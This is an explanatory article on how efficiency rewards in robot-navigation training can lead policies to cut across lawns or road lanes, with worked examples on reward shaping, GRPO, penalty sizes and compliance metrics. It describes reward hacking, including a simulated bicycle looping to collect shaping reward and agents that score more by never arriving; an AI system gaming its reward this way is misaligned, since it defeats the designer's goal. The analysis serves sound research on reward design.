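# Shortcut-taking in reward-trained robot navigation: how efficiency rewards can send robots through places they should avoid

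## How a navigation robot is trained by imitation and by reward

Socially aware navigation is the study of how robots move among people. It dates to the late 1990s, when museums in Germany and the United States used the robots RHINO and MINERVA to guide visitors, and it now includes robots that travel city streets. These robots have to reach their destinations while following the customs of the people around them. Shortcut-taking is the failure in which a robot saves distance or time by crossing a space it should avoid, such as a lawn, a traffic lane, or the gap between two people in conversation. Even a robot with good sensors and an accurate map can do this if its training favoured short routes and did not account for the custom it broke.

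In point-goal navigation, the basic task, the robot gets the coordinates of a target and has to walk there. *SocialNav* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a street-navigation model built at Amap, part of the Alibaba Group. At each step, the model takes in a short run of recent images from one camera, the camera's position for each image, and the target's coordinates. It then outputs the next five waypoints, which are points on the ground a little way ahead. The robot walks towards them and takes new images, and the model calculates new waypoints.

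The policy is the function that turns images, positions and a target into waypoints. In current systems it is a large neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters until it produces good waypoints. Because the policy plans only a few steps ahead, a shortcut across a lawn is a series of small choices, each of which looked good by the standard used in training.

### Passable ground and permitted ground

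Physically passable ground is any surface the robot can cross without falling, getting stuck or hitting something. A four-legged robot can cross mown grass about as easily as paving, and a bus lane more easily than either.

A socially traversable region is narrower. Outdoors, Guo and colleagues define it as ground where both the law and common social norms permit pedestrians to walk: sidewalks, pedestrian streets, marked crosswalks, plazas and open staircases. They exclude motor lanes, bike lanes, green belts, ornamental lawns, flower beds and water. Indoors, they count all floor without obstacles as traversable. Human annotators drew these boundaries by hand on street images. It is hard to see how else to get them, because a lawn meant for sitting on can have the same grass as an ornamental one.

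This definition covers only the ground. It leaves out the space around people, which moves with them, so a robot can stay on the pavement the whole way and still cut in front of someone.

### Copying a demonstrator

Imitation learning trains the policy to reproduce paths produced by a person or by a planner with a full map. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, each training example pairs a camera image with the demonstrator's next move. The policy predicts a move from each image, and training reduces the difference between that prediction and the demonstrator's move. Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that this difference is the learning signal. The method is attractive because nobody has to specify what makes a path good, and few people could write out the rules they follow on a pavement.

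In imitation learning, small errors accumulate. Demonstrations cover the places where a competent walker goes, so a policy that drifts half a metre towards the kerb gets an image unlike anything in its training data, predicts less accurately, and drifts further. This is called covariate shift. *DART* (2017) describes an early case in which a self-driving car trained by imitation steered towards the edge of the road and could not recover.

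In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of steps, a standard result that *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) restates. This is because a longer trip raises both the chance of going wrong and the number of steps wasted afterward. Suppose a policy goes wrong at one step in a thousand and never recovers. Over 100 steps, it has about a one in ten chance of going wrong and wastes 50 steps on average when it does, so the expected loss is about 5 steps. Over 200 steps, the expected loss is about 19 steps, nearly four times as much. A policy that recovered immediately from every error would lose 0.1 steps over the shorter trip and 0.2 over the longer one.

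That is a worst case, though. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that practitioners have often found cloning effective. Cloning also does well on the benchmarks common in the imitation literature of the time, which the paper takes as a sign that those benchmarks are too easy. DAgger reduces the growth in error from quadratic to linear by letting the learner act, asking the expert what to do in each situation the learner reaches, and training on the answers. According to *DART*, this is tedious for human supervisors and may require the robot to visit dangerous places during training, which rules out much of its use near traffic. Guo and colleagues instead create the mistakes in simulation. They start the robot to one side of the correct path, turn it 45 to 90 degrees away from the path's direction, and supply a demonstration that rejoins the route five metres on.

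The other problem with imitation is that a demonstration shows the robot a path but not the reason for it. This problem matters more for shortcuts, and steadying the robot on its path does not fix it. If a demonstrator walks around a lawn, the recorded curve fits the rule "keep off the grass", but it fits "follow the grey surface" and "stay two metres from the hedge" just as well. These rules all give the same path on the training street, but they give different paths on a street where a gravel walk runs beside a smooth grey cycle lane. Guo and colleagues argue along these lines that cloning copies only surface actions and misses the causal structure behind norms, and they give this as their reason for adding reinforcement learning. They treat the point as common knowledge rather than testing it directly. It also only partly supports using rewards, because a reward score leaves out the reason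 too unless somebody has built it in.

### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the policy by trial. The robot, usually a simulated one, takes an action, the situation changes, and the training program returns a number, the reward. Training makes actions that lead to more reward more likely. What counts is the total over the whole trip, called the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

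Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Discounting therefore makes shorter routes to the same reward worth more, even if the designer includes no explicit reward for speed. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for arriving is worth about 0.61 if the route takes 50 steps and about 0.45 if a detour makes it 80, so the extra 30 steps lower the value of arriving by about 0.16.

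The reward at each step is normally a weighted sum of terms, R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …, where each term measures one thing and its weight sets how much that thing counts, with a weight of zero removing the term. The weights determine which trade-offs raise the total reward. If each second of travel subtracts 0.1 and each intrusion into someone's personal space subtracts 0.5, then (ignoring discounting) an intrusion that saves more than five seconds raises the total, and a policy trained on that sum will tend to learn to intrude.

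*Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) surveys more than a hundred works that apply deep RL (RL with neural networks) to this problem. The list below gives the usual reward terms, with figures for arrival and collision from *SocNavGym* (Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues, 2023), a simulator for training such robots.

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Arrival | +1 when the robot comes within a set radius of the goal |
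| Progress | points in proportion to each reduction in the distance to the goal |
| Time | a penalty for exceeding a time limit |
| Collision | −1 for touching a person or an object |
| Smoothness | a bonus for gentle path angles |
| Social compliance | a penalty for moving against the flow of pedestrians |

Progress, time and path-length terms are all efficiency rewards. One form of progress reward, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged. Kabir and Mysorewala warn that time penalties may be a poor fit for dense crowds, where safety and social norms should come first, and that penalties for entering forbidden zones can make a robot inefficient if the zones are too large. They also report that every work they cover penalizes the robot for coming uncomfortably close to a person. Nearly all the social terms they describe similarly protect individuals, groups and conversations.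 A robot trained with only these social terms can therefore cross an empty lawn without penalty.

Even where people are present, the social term can be crude. The common reward that Kapoor and colleagues write out has four cases: −1 for a collision, +1 for arrival, a penalty that grows linearly as the robot comes closer than 0.6 metres to somebody, and otherwise the progress reward. The penalty is the same whether the robot approaches from in front or from behind, although studies of personal space have found that the direction matters to people. A robot that passes between two people talking also receives no penalty if it stays at least 0.6 metres from each.

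### Comparing several paths for one scene

Developers often combine the two methods, starting with imitation. An untrained policy moves at random and would almost never find a route that follows the pavement, uses the crosswalk and reaches the destination, so reinforcement learning (RL) would have little good behaviour to reinforce. Imitation provides a policy that already navigates sensibly. RL then scores the paths that policy produces, including its mistakes, and lets the designer express a preference that the demonstrations left implicit.

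SocialNav's last training stage uses a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an RL method. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to train a language model on mathematics problems. Many RL algorithms train a second network to predict the reward, then compare the actual reward with the prediction. GRPO drops the second network and compares each output's reward with the rewards of other outputs for the same input.

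In each round of robot training, the policy receives a single scene and generates several paths for it, and the reward function scores each path. The algorithm calculates a path's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the path's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then makes paths with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with a limit on how far one update can move the policy. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop for flow policies, the type SocialNav uses to generate paths. A flow policy turns random noise into a path by following learned directions, and only the initial noise is random. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that too little randomness made training image generators much less efficient, so they added fresh noise during generation. SocialNav's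 developers adopted this idea.

One example has three sampled paths at a street corner with a lawn on the inside of the bend. Their rewards are made up and contain only efficiency terms. The mean reward is 3, and the standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean) is √(2/3), or about 0.82.

| Path | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the pavement | 2 | −1 | −1.22 |
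| Clips the edge of the lawn | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes straight across | 4 | +1 | +1.22 |

Training now makes the lawn crossing more likely. Suppose the paths differ much less, with rewards of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1. The standard deviation shrinks by the same factor as the differences, so the advantages are again −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Because of the division by the standard deviation, a tiny saving in distance can change the policy as much as a large one if the paths differ in nothing else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes the same bias in language models, where questions that a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong receive larger advantages. A variant called Dr. GRPO, one of the three methods compared in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, omits this division.

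If a social term is added to the earlier rewards of 2, 3 and 4, taking 1.5 points from the path that clips the lawn and 3 from the path that crosses it, the totals become 2, 1.5 and 1. The advantages are then exactly reversed, with +1.22 for the pavement and −1.22 for the crossing. This works only because one of the three paths kept to the pavement. If all three had gone straight across and lost 3 points each, the mean would also have dropped by 3, and the penalty would not have affected the comparison. GRPO can favour lawful behaviour only if the policy sometimes produces it, which is a further reason to begin with imitation.

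How much of the imitated behaviour remains after RL depends on the reward and on how much training may change the policy. The GRPO objective in *DeepSeekMath* includes a penalty for drifting from a reference policy. Liu and colleagues found that without such a penalty, one of their image generators lost its variety as its reward rose.

### Taking one part out

An ablation is an experiment that removes one component of a system, keeps the rest, and compares the results. This is easy with a weighted sum. Guo and colleagues set the weight of their social term to zero, retrained with all other training settings unchanged, and tested the policies trained with and without the term. Their measures included SPL, which combines success with directness of route, and DCR, the share of distance on socially traversable ground.

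If the two policies then differ by more than the chance variation between training runs, the missing term caused the difference in that system, with those data and weights. Repeated runs are needed to estimate the chance variation. With a different starting policy, the term might have mattered less or more. GRPO complicates the comparison because removing a term changes the standard deviation used to scale the remaining terms, so they may affect training more or less strongly than before.

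Kapoor and colleagues replaced the straight-line discomfort penalty with a model trained on people's opinions of robot behaviour. In their busiest simulated room, the robot's average closest distance to a person rose from 1.38 to 1.74 metres, and the share of trips that ran out of time fell from 53 to 4 per cent. But the new reward also gave credit for progress while the robot was within 0.6 metres of somebody, which the old one did not, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed to these results.

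## Why cutting across a lawn can score higher: a worked example

A robot stands at one corner of a rectangular lawn measuring 40 metres by 30, and its goal is the opposite corner. It is permitted to travel only on the pavement around the edge, a route of 70 metres. The diagonal across the grass is 50 metres. The robot moves at 1 metre per second on either surface, the grass is firm and empty, and the reward has no term for crossing it. The lawn and its numbers are made up, but the reward uses the usual terms for progress, time and arrival.

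A reward for getting closer to the goal does not by itself send the robot over the grass when the reward is added up over a whole trip without discounting.

### Progress adds up to the same total on both routes

Suppose the robot earns one point for each metre by which it reduces its straight-line distance to the goal, and loses one point for each metre it adds. Write d₀ for the distance at the start, d₁ for the distance after one second, and so on up to d_T at the end. The total is

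(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (d_T−1 − d_T) = d₀ − d_T

Every distance except the first and last appears twice, once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. The robot starts 50 metres from the goal and ends at the goal, so the total is 50 on either route.

The points come at different times, though. On the diagonal, the robot earns one point per metre all the way. On the pavement, it starts 50 metres from the goal and is still 30 metres away after the 40-metre side, so it earns only 20 points over those 40 metres. It earns the other 30 on the 30-metre side, which leads straight to the goal. A robot that took a wrong turning and came back would also finish with 50, because it would lose points on the way out and regain them on the way back.

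The progress reward alone therefore gives the robot no reason to cross the lawn or to stay off it, so even a small additional term can decide the route.

### What puts the lawn ahead

The simplest such term is a time penalty. If the robot loses 0.05 points per second, it loses 3.5 points on the pavement route and 2.5 on the diagonal, so cutting across the lawn scores 1.0 point higher.

Discounting has a similar effect. With a reward of 10 for arriving and a discount factor of 0.99 per second, the robot that crosses the lawn in 50 seconds earns a discounted reward of 10 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 6.05, while the robot that takes the pavement in 70 seconds earns 10 × 0.99⁷⁰ = 4.95. A designer whose robot too often fails to arrive might raise the arrival reward to 100, but this would also increase the lawn's advantage from 1.1 to 11.

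Discounting also breaks the cancellation in the progress reward. The distance d₁ now enters the sum with a weight of −1 from the first step and +0.99 from the second, and a similar mismatch leaves a small remainder at every step. The diagonal benefits because it earns its points earlier, when they are discounted less. The discounted progress is 39.5 on the lawn and 34.8 on the pavement. This lead of 4.7 is much larger than the lead from the time penalty, even though the progress reward favored neither route before discounting.

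Crossing the lawn can also score higher if the training program scores only part of the trip, such as the first 5 metres. On the diagonal, the robot gets 5.0 metres closer to the goal in that distance. On the pavement, if it sets off along the longer side, it ends up √(35² + 30²) = 46.1 metres from the goal, which is only 3.9 metres closer. It would make up the difference later, on the 30-metre side, but the scoring stops before then.

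How much this matters depends on the RL method. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, point out that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm, works from the rewards of single steps and from sums over short stretches. PPO also has a second network that predicts future reward. An accurate prediction corrects the comparison between the two routes, because it includes the progress each robot has left to earn, which is 46.1 points on the pavement and 45 on the lawn. GRPO has no such network. Guo and colleagues' reward for SocialNav includes a term for efficient progress, which has the same bias as the 5-metre window if it scores only the five waypoints in each output.

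### The shaping theorem

Progress rewards are an example of reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to help a robot learn a task whose main reward comes only at the end. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. Their condition uses a potential, written Φ, which is any function that gives a number to each state (the robot's situation at one moment). When the robot moves from state s to state s′, the extra reward must be

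F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, restates the result: adding a term of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

The proof is the same cancellation as on the lawn, with the discount factor in the right place. Over a trip of T steps, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

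[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first step adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it, and the terms for every later state except the last cancel in the same way. If the trip goes on forever, γᵀ shrinks to zero, and so does γᵀΦ(s_T) as long as Φ is bounded. If the trip ends, the designer sets Φ to zero in every state where it can end. In both cases only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the robot started, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

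For the lawn, a natural choice of potential is minus the distance to the goal, −d(s). The extra reward for a step is then d(s) − 0.99 × d(s′), and its discounted total is exactly 50 on both routes. A robot that never moves also gets 50, because it earns 50 − 0.99 × 50 = 0.5 points each second, and the discounted sum of 0.5 points a second forever is 50.

The theorem also has a converse, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, sets out. If an extra reward does not have the potential-based form, there is some environment and some task reward for which it makes every optimal policy wrong. Roughly, such a reward gives different totals to two ways of behaving that should receive the same total, and it is possible to construct a task that prefers the one with the lower total by a margin smaller than that difference. Progress rewards of other forms do not necessarily cause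 trouble on every task, but the designer has to check.

By the theorem, shaping preserves whichever policy is best under the designer's original reward, even if that policy breaks a social rule. If that reward penalizes time but has no term for grass, the best policy crosses the lawn with or without shaping.

A designer also cannot use a potential to keep the robot off the lawn. Suppose the potential is 5 points lower everywhere on the grass. The robot loses about 5 points when it steps onto the lawn and gets about 5 back when it steps off, and the discounted total for the trip is unchanged. The potential may steer an inexperienced robot away from the grass for a while, but it cannot change which route scores highest.

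*Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) uses a potential of this kind for a robot in a dense crowd. The potential combines the distance to the goal with penalties for coming too close to people, while the collision penalty is part of the ordinary reward. By the theorem's logic, only the ordinary reward can give the robot a lasting reason to keep its distance. Zhang et al. do not claim the theorem's guarantee, because the theorem assumes that the robot observes the full state, and their robot observes only part of it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar, less cautiously, argue that the cancellation holds along every path, whatever the robot can observe, and therefore for any policy's average return, apart from a small remainder when an episode runs out of time. Their argument seems sound for the ranking of policies, but it does not show how well a robot with a limited view will learn.

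### Progress rewards that fail the conditions

The plain reward of one point per metre doesn't meet the theorem's conditions when the discount factor is below 1, because its formula lacks the γ. That is why discounted progress favoured the lawn. Scoring only the first few metres can also favour the lawn, even when the reward has the correct formula, because the term γᵀΦ(s_T) no longer disappears. Over the first five seconds, the potential-based version gives 7.2 points on the diagonal and 6.2 on the pavement.

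The common reward that Kapoor and colleagues wrote out fails in another way. It includes no progress term when the robot is within 0.6 metres of a person, so those steps are missing from the sum and the terms around them no longer cancel.

A one-sided bonus rewards the robot for getting closer to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. On the lawn, a robot could step one metre toward the goal and one metre back forever, earning a point every two seconds. With the discount factor of 0.99, this adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50.3 points. Crossing the lawn directly and collecting the arrival reward gives only 45.5, so the robot scores higher by never arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in a loop, repeatedly collecting its shaping reward instead of travelling to the goal.

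Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a one-sided bonus in a small simulation. Their agent moved on a nine-by-nine grid and could see only a patch of cells around it. In one task it had to find the single opening in a wall. The other task replaced the wall with a strip of lava, and stepping into the lava ended the episode. With the one-sided bonus, none of 20 training runs of 3 million steps each learned either task, and the trained agents went in loops in almost every test. When the researchers put the same straight-line distance into potential-based form, the agents' average final success was 97 per cent on the wall task and 61 per cent on the lava task.

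In the same experiment, the rule for end states had the side effect of making untrained agents die more often. With a potential that is minus the distance to the goal, stepping into lava ends the episode and gives the agent a reward for all of the remaining distance at once. Halfway along the path, this reward was about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step toward the goal. Lava is still never the best choice, because an agent that reaches the goal receives the same discounted total in smaller amounts, plus the arrival reward. But during the first 500,000 steps, with the larger of two fields of view, agents died in 53 per cent of episodes with the straight-line potential and in 23 per cent without shaping.

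Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the potential on cells next to the lava, but this did not protect the agents, and the death rate was 56 per cent. They treat the death rates as exploratory, and ten runs per condition on a tiny map are weak evidence about real robots. Still, the rates fit what the theorem implies about a lawn marked only in a potential.

Their most useful result for a street robot comes from comparing two distance measures, the straight-line distance and the length of the shortest path around the lava. On the lava task with the larger view, the success rate averaged over training was 0.84 with the path distance, 0.45 with the straight-line distance, and 0.56 with no shaping. The path distance guided the agent to the opening, while the straight-line distance could guide it into the lava.

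A similar change would help with the 5-metre window on the lawn. Suppose the progress reward uses the remaining distance along the pavement, plus the distance back to the nearest pavement if the robot is on the grass. After 5 metres on the pavement, the remaining distance has fallen from 70 metres to 65. After 5 metres on the diagonal, the robot is 3 metres from the nearest pavement and would then have 66 metres to go, so the remaining distance has fallen only to 69. Over the short window, the pavement route now earns 5 and the diagonal earns 1. However, the designer needs a map of the permitted ground during training, and without discounting, both routes still earn 70 over the whole trip.

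The path distance also had an unexplained failure. On the wall task with the smaller view, 3 of 10 runs that used it never learned, while every run without shaping learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the reward for standing still, which is the 0.5 points per second in the lawn example. When they shifted the potential so that standing still lost points, 2 of 10 runs failed anyway. A reward can make the best policy harder to find in training even when it doesn't change which policy is best.

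### How large a penalty has to be

A potential cannot make the pavement the better route, so the reward needs an ordinary penalty for each metre the robot walks on grass. The diagonal crosses 50 metres of grass and saves 20 seconds, which is worth 1.0 point at a time penalty of 0.05 points per second. If the grass penalty has to outweigh only this time saving, 0.02 points per metre makes the two routes score equally, and anything higher makes the pavement score higher.

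But the robot has more than two routes to choose from. It can follow the pavement for part of the way and then cut the corner. If the cut replaces a metres of one side and b metres of the next, its length is √(a² + b²), and the walking distance saved per metre of grass is

(a + b)/√(a² + b²) − 1

For the full diagonal, this is 70/50 − 1 = 0.4. It is largest when a and b are equal, which gives √2 − 1, or about 0.414. The penalty per metre therefore has to be more than 0.414 times the time cost per metre, or 0.0207 here. (At other speeds, the time cost per metre is the cost per second divided by the speed.)

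The small difference between 0.02 and 0.0207 can matter. At a penalty of 0.0205, the full diagonal scores 0.025 points less than the pavement. But a robot that walks 10 metres along the longer side and then cuts across at 45 degrees saves 17.6 metres, crosses 42.4 metres of grass, and scores 0.009 points more than the pavement. A designer who tested only the full diagonal would wrongly conclude that the penalty was sufficient.

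A penalty just below the threshold has almost no effect on the best route. For a cut at 45 degrees, the net gain is the length of the cut multiplied by (0.0207 − p), where p is the penalty per metre of grass. When p is below 0.0207, each additional metre of grass raises the total, so the best cut is as long as the lawn allows. The full diagonal remains the best route for any penalty up to 0.0125. At 0.019, the best route still crosses 43.5 metres of grass, but above 0.0207 it crosses none. A designer who raised the penalty gradually would see little change in how far the robot travelled on the lawn until it stopped using the lawn altogether.

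This assumes that training finds the best route. Randomness in training may blur the change, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation tends to preserve it. A penalty of 0.019 reduces the full diagonal's lead over the pavement from 1.0 to 0.05, but if the policy samples only these two routes, the diagonal's advantage is exactly the same as with no penalty.

The other incentives require larger penalties. For each incentive on its own, the table gives the penalty at which the full diagonal and the pavement score equally. In the two discounted cases, discounting also shrinks the penalty, so the total penalty for 50 metres of grass is only 39.5 times p.

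| What favours the lawn | The lawn's lead | Penalty per metre that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Time cost of 0.05 per second | 1.0 | 0.020 |
| Arrival reward of 10, discounted at 0.99 | 1.1 | 0.028 |
| Progress, discounted at 0.99 | 4.7 | 0.12 |
| Progress over the first 5 metres only | 1.1 | 0.22 |

The 5-metre window requires a penalty eleven times as large as the time cost does, because the penalty must offset a lead of 1.1 points over only 5 metres of grass. If a designer bases the penalty on the time cost and then trains the robot on short stretches, the robot will cross the lawn. When a reward combines several of these incentives, the penalty has to outweigh their combined lead.

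A very high penalty would remove all these incentives, but the higher the penalty, the farther the robot will walk to avoid the grass. With a time cost of 0.05 per metre and a penalty of 0.22, the robot gains by walking up to 4.4 extra metres to avoid one metre of lawn. That may be reasonable for an ornamental lawn, but less so if roadworks have blocked the pavement and the alternative is a long way around.

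### When engineers want shortcuts

Some designers reward shortcuts on purpose. In *Path-conditioned Reinforcement Learning-based Local Planning for Long-Range Navigation*, Haro, Richter and colleagues (2026) trained a policy at ETH Zürich for a four-legged robot that receives a planned route and a view from a depth camera. A separate planner produces the route from a map that may be coarse or wrong, so the route can contain needless detours or pass through obstacles. The researchers wanted the robot to treat the route as advice and leave it when the camera showed a better path.

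The reward has terms for being close to the goal and for moving smoothly, and penalties for collisions and for tilting too far. It also includes a shortcut bonus. At each time step, the training program calculates the robot's advance along the planned route as a share of the route's length. If the advance exceeds a threshold, the robot receives a bonus equal to the advance. A robot that follows the route advances only a little at each step, but one that cuts across a loop in the route can advance a long way at once when it rejoins the route.

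The bonus made little difference on most trips. Haro and colleagues tested the policy in simulation with deliberately poor routes, which were noisy and at least a quarter longer than necessary. On trips of up to 60 metres, success rates with and without the bonus differed by at most 3 percentage points. On trips of 60 to 70 metres, the policy trained with the bonus succeeded 70 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the policy trained without it. This large gain appears in only one distance range, and chance variation between training runs could account for some of it.

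The researchers also tried the robot in a university building, on a planned route they had chosen to reduce stair climbing. The robot kept to it and passed by other routes with more stairs. Those routes were similar in length, however, so the test does not show what the robot would do if taking the stairs saved 20 metres.

A planned detour may be a mistake in the map or a deliberate way to avoid something, and this reward doesn't distinguish the two. If the planner sent the robot around a lawn with firm, level grass, crossing it would incur no collision or tilt penalties, and the bonus could add to the incentive to cross. Rewarding short routes is reasonable in itself, so the fault would be the lack of a penalty for crossing the grass. A large enough penalty could keep the robot off the lawn while the bonus still rewarded it for cutting across an empty plaza.

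## How shortcuts and compliance are measured

The two lawn routes, 70 metres of pavement and 50 metres of grass, are a convenient way to test the scores that researchers use for navigation robots. The diagonal can score lower than the pavement, the same or higher, depending on which score is used and which path is chosen as the reference. Benchmark designers can easily leave the choice of reference path unstated.

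### Reaching the goal

The success rate (SR) is the share of test trips, or episodes, in which the robot reaches its goal. Researchers differ on how close the robot must get. In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) present a working group's recommendations for navigation research, including a default radius of twice the robot's width. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives 3 metres as typical for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), a competition that includes navigation among simulated people, requires the robot to come within 0.2 metres. Guo and colleagues count a trip as a success if the robot comes within 3 metres of the target with fewer than three collisions, so a trip could count even if the robot hit two things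 and stopped in the road outside the right building.

Route completion (RC) gives a failed trip partial credit. Guo and colleagues define it as

RC = d(start, stopping point) / d(start, goal)

where d is the length of the shortest route between two points. A robot that gets stuck at the first corner of the lawn, after 40 metres of pavement, has an RC of 40/70 = 0.57 if d follows the pavement and 40/50 = 0.80 if d can cross the grass. Taken literally, the formula would also give credit for walking 40 metres in the wrong direction, because it uses the distance from the start and not the distance left to the goal.

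### Path length and the choice of reference

Success weighted by path length (SPL) combines arrival with directness:

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of trips, Sᵢ is 1 if trip i succeeds and 0 if it fails, pᵢ is the length of the path the robot took, and ℓᵢ is the reference length, the length of the shortest path from start to goal. A robot scores 0.5 if it always arrives but travels twice the reference length, or if it arrives on only half its trips but takes the shortest path on those. Anderson and colleagues recommended SPL as the main measure of navigation performance, with the number of infractions, such as contact with obstacles, as an optional extra.

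The reference path was the shortest path in the environment. This definition needed little explanation because the standard test scenes were building interiors, where a robot may usually go wherever it fits. On a street, the shortest passable path and the shortest permitted path can differ a lot.

Whatever the reference length, SPL never scores a shorter successful path below a longer one. If the reference for the lawn is the permitted 70 metres, the pavement route scores 70/70 = 1 and the diagonal scores 70/max(50, 70), which is also 1, so the score doesn't reveal the shortcut. If the reference is the passable 50 metres, the diagonal still scores 1, but the pavement route scores 50/70 = 0.71, so the robot loses 0.29 for obeying the rule.

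The 70-metre reference also lets a robot offset wasted distance by crossing the lawn. A robot that takes this shortcut can wander for 20 extra metres and still score 1, because its total is only 70 metres, whereas one that keeps to the pavement and wanders just as far scores 70/90 = 0.78. A clumsy robot therefore gains from the shortcut even when the reference is the permitted route.

A benchmark therefore has to state which surfaces the reference path may cross, and whether it may cross a road away from the marked crossings. Publishing the shortest path length with and without these restrictions for every trip would be better still. The ratio of the two lengths, 1.4 for the lawn, shows how much longer the permitted route is than the shortcut. A trip with a ratio of 1 offers no shortcut, so good behaviour there is no evidence that the robot avoids shortcuts.

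Guo and colleagues describe their SPL only as the measure used in earlier navigation work and don't specify the reference path. They attribute a small fall in SPL after reinforcement learning to the robot keeping to walkways. That makes sense if the reference path can cross forbidden ground. If it can't, a fully compliant robot can score 1, and the fall needs some other explanation, such as the robot staying farther from obstacles.

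SPL also doesn't measure time. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that pausing or turning on the spot doesn't lower a robot's score. This is partly an advantage for a robot among people, since it can wait for someone to pass without a penalty, although stepping around them may lower its score. The same sidestep lowers the score more on a shorter trip, which is why *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) warns against comparing SPL between sets of trips with very different lengths. Two extra metres reduce the score to 0.83 on a 10-metre trip and to 0.98 on a 100-metre trip.

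### The share of permitted ground

The distance compliance rate (DCR) measures directly what SPL leaves out. For one trip, Guo and colleagues define it as

DCR = (distance on socially traversable ground) / (total distance) if the trip succeeds, and 0 if it fails

and they average it over all trips. The time compliance rate (TCR) has the same form, with time in place of distance. The table gives scores for the two lawn routes and for the partial cut from the earlier calculation, in which the robot walks 10 metres along the pavement and then crosses 42.4 metres of grass.

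| Route | Length | SPL, 70 m reference | SPL, 50 m reference | DCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 70 m | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Diagonal | 50 m | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Partial cut | 52.4 m | 1 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

TCR equals DCR when the robot moves at a constant speed, but they differ when its speed varies. Stopping for a minute lowers TCR if the robot is in a bus lane and raises it if the robot is on the pavement, even though the rest of the trip is no more or less lawful. DCR stays the same because the robot covers no distance while stopped.

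Setting failures to zero prevents a robot that stops after one metre of pavement from earning a perfect score. It also means that DCR mixes two abilities. Averaged over all trips,

DCR = SR × (average compliant share among successful trips)

A robot that arrives on 95 per cent of its trips and travels 80 per cent of the distance on permitted ground has a DCR of 0.76, the same as a robot that arrives on 76 per cent of its trips and never leaves permitted ground. Dividing DCR by SR gives compliance given success, which is 0.80 for the first robot and 1.00 for the second. On Guo and colleagues' benchmark, SocialNav has more than twice the DCR of CityWalker, the best of the earlier models, but it also arrives 1.8 times as often. The two models are closer on compliance given success, at 96 per cent for SocialNav and 76 per cent for CityWalker.

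Compliance given success has its own bias, because two robots may succeed on different trips. A robot that fails wherever the permitted route is complicated will succeed only on trips where complying is easy. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon, 2026) describes a similar problem in simulated crowds. Some robots with a poor field of view kept farther from people than better-equipped robots, but they also succeeded less often, and the researchers suspected that their successful trips had been less crowded. Comparing two robots only on trips that both completed removes most of this bias, though it discards the hardest trips.

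DCR also ignores severity, so two metres of traffic lane count the same as two metres of grass. On a 100-metre trip, a robot that crosses a 7-metre road away from the crossing has a DCR of 0.93, while one that walks 20 metres along the edge of a lawn has 0.80, so the more dangerous trip gets the better score. On a longer trip, the same 7 metres of road would lower the score less but be just as dangerous. Reporting the metres travelled on each kind of surface would avoid both problems without requiring agreement on how many metres of lawn equal one metre of road.

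### Distance from people

A robot that stays on the pavement has a DCR of 1 even if it brushes past everyone it meets. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) recommends reporting a broad set of standard measures, several of which concern people. The minimum distance is the closest the robot comes to anyone during a trip, but it doesn't show how long the robot stays that close. Personal-space measures give the share of the trip that the robot spends inside, or outside, a set distance from people.

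Time to collision is the time until the robot and a person would touch if both kept their current speed and direction, and researchers report the lowest value on the trip. If a robot and a pedestrian are 4 metres apart and approach each other head-on at 1 metre per second each, the time to collision is 2 seconds. If the robot instead follows the pedestrian at 1.5 metres per second, with the same gap and the pedestrian's speed unchanged, it is 8 seconds. A robot that moves alongside a stranger at arm's length is never on a collision course, so the intrusion shows up only in the distance measures.

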